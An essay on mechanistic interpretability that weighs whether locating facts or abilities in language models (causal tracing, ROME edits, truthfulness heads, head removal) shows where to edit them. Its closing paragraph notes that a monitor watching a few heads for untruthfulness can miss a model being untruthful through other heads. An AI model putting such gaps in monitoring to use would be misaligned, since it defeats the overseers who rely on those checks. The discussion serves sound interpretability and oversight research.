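If a function has a location, an engineer might expect to change the function by editing the network there. The best-known attempt, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), investigated where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. It used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name with random noise and then restores one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right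 answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Layers of ordinary neurons accounted for most of the recovery, with a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle layers of neurons act as a memory that receives a subject and returns stored facts about it. Each of these layers ends with a weight matrix W that turns a list of activations k (the "key") into an output Wk (the "value"). Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one entry of this memory in three steps.

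1. Find the key k\* for the subject by averaging the activations at its last token over several short texts.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", without disturbing its general idea of what the subject is.
3. Change the weights to W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*), where the matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text.

Multiplying the new weights by k\* gives exactly v\*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, the edit doesn't change the output for any key at right angles to k\*, so unrelated memories stay intact.

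After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the question was rephrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edits. Edits also generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effect had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

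However, that comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts known to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. It should have been positive if where a fact is stored determined where to edit it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8. Editing also worked on many facts whose tracing peak was well outside the layers that editors normally use.

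Part of this result could be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success and with less effective editing methods, for which the layer explained a smaller share of the variation. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, which is the task most like tracing. In every combination, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

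Their explanation is that one layer can override what an earlier or later layer supplies. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer is little evidence of where the fact was originally stored.

### Edits that work almost anywhere

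In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) argued this last point further, using truthfulness instead of single facts. Earlier researchers had found the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the model Alpaca-7B, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a suitable vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, and the same procedure was much less effective on random heads. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads.

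Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple recipe with edits trained to produce truthful answers. Training edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training them across all the heads, but training them at 16 random heads was often just as good. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five where an edit matched training across all the heads. None of those five heads distinguished true answers well.

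Each "single head" edit could write only through the chosen head, but the edit's strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it could use information that the chosen head lacked. The results are therefore weaker evidence about what a single head can do alone, but they strengthen the main argument because they illustrate how an edit can succeed at a place that does not hold the relevant information.

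A network of two units shows the difference. Suppose the output is a + b, where a carries the signal x and b is always 0. Removing a destroys the signal, while removing b has no effect. But we can raise the output by 5 equally well by adding 5 to either unit.

### Removing heads to improve a task

For one kind of change, finding the location and finding a useful intervention seem to coincide. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal improves a model's performance on a task. They removed each head in turn from three language models of about 3 billion parameters, with 576 to 672 heads each. They then tested every combination of up to three of the ten most promising heads, kept the best one, and measured its effect on questions not used in the search.

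Accuracy rose for all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent, but most gains were far smaller. On a programming test of 500 problems, two of the models solved only eight or nine more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that successful training can produce such heads. In their simplified model, two tasks share an input U. Task A requires ignoring U, while task B requires multiplying it by a. Because the model cannot distinguish the tasks, it minimises overall error by multiplying U by a/2. With a = 2, the average squared error is 1 on each task.

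The model has three heads, and every head can use every input. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from very small random weights concentrates each input in a single head, chosen at random. The head that receives U therefore has a (2/3)² = 4/9 chance of holding neither of the two inputs that are each useful to only one task. If it holds neither, removing it lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4, which makes the model worse overall.

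The proof assumes fixed features that cannot mix, data without noise, and training on the whole data distribution at every step. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it explains the gains in real language models. One way to test whether it does would be to measure SmolLM3's other abilities after the heads are removed. If its arithmetic improves because those heads served a conflicting task, some other ability should get worse.

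### Where a function is and where to change it

Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing by saying that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing asks which parts of the model carry a fact, and editing asks where an intervention can best change what the model says. On this view, a unit has two separate scores. One is its contribution, measured by a lesion or a patch. The other is the best result that any permitted edit to that unit can achieve. In the network that computes a + b, the two scores come apart completely:

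| Unit | Share of the signal lost on removal | Best result from an edit |
|---|---|---|
| a | all | full success |
| b | none | full success |

As this reply shows, the ease of editing b is no evidence against the claim that the signal is located in a. But Meng and colleagues then lose some of their evidence, because if failed predictions about editing do not count against a location, successful edits cannot count in its favour. The claim then has to rest on lesions and patches, whose results can depend on how they are done. For facts in GPT-2 XL, how clear the peak was depended on whether the subject was corrupted with noise or replaced with another subject.

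Tracing predicted how well an edit would erase a fact hardly any better than how well it would insert a new one. Erasure may be no fairer a test of where a fact is stored, because Hase and colleagues erased facts by changing weights until the right answer became unlikely, and an edit can do that by overriding a memory that remains intact elsewhere. A more direct test would remove the traced layers' contribution for each fact and check whether that fact disappears while others survive.

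The reply gives less support to the idea of a best place to intervene, which exists only if some units give clearly better results than others. Wang and Veitch found that random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, so there was no best place at the level of heads. The answer may differ between abilities. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that choosing located components helps when engineers train a model to forget factual knowledge, and attributes this to circuits in the layers of ordinary neurons, which tend to stay in the same place during further training. Circuits made of attention heads are more likely to move, so the locations found before training may be out of date by the end.

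Knowing a function's location is most useful when the planned change is to remove components. Bair and colleagues could disable particular abilities by removing the heads they had located, and Nguyen and colleagues could improve some abilities the same way. Both groups found the heads by measuring the effect of removal, which was what they wanted to predict. Someone who plans to insert a fact or retrain a skill would do better to try that change in each candidate location and compare the results.

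Monitoring requires a stronger form of localisation than control does. An engineer who watches 16 heads to catch a model being untruthful needs those heads to be necessary for the behaviour, not just sufficient to control it. If the model can also be untruthful through the other 1,008 heads, the monitor can miss it.
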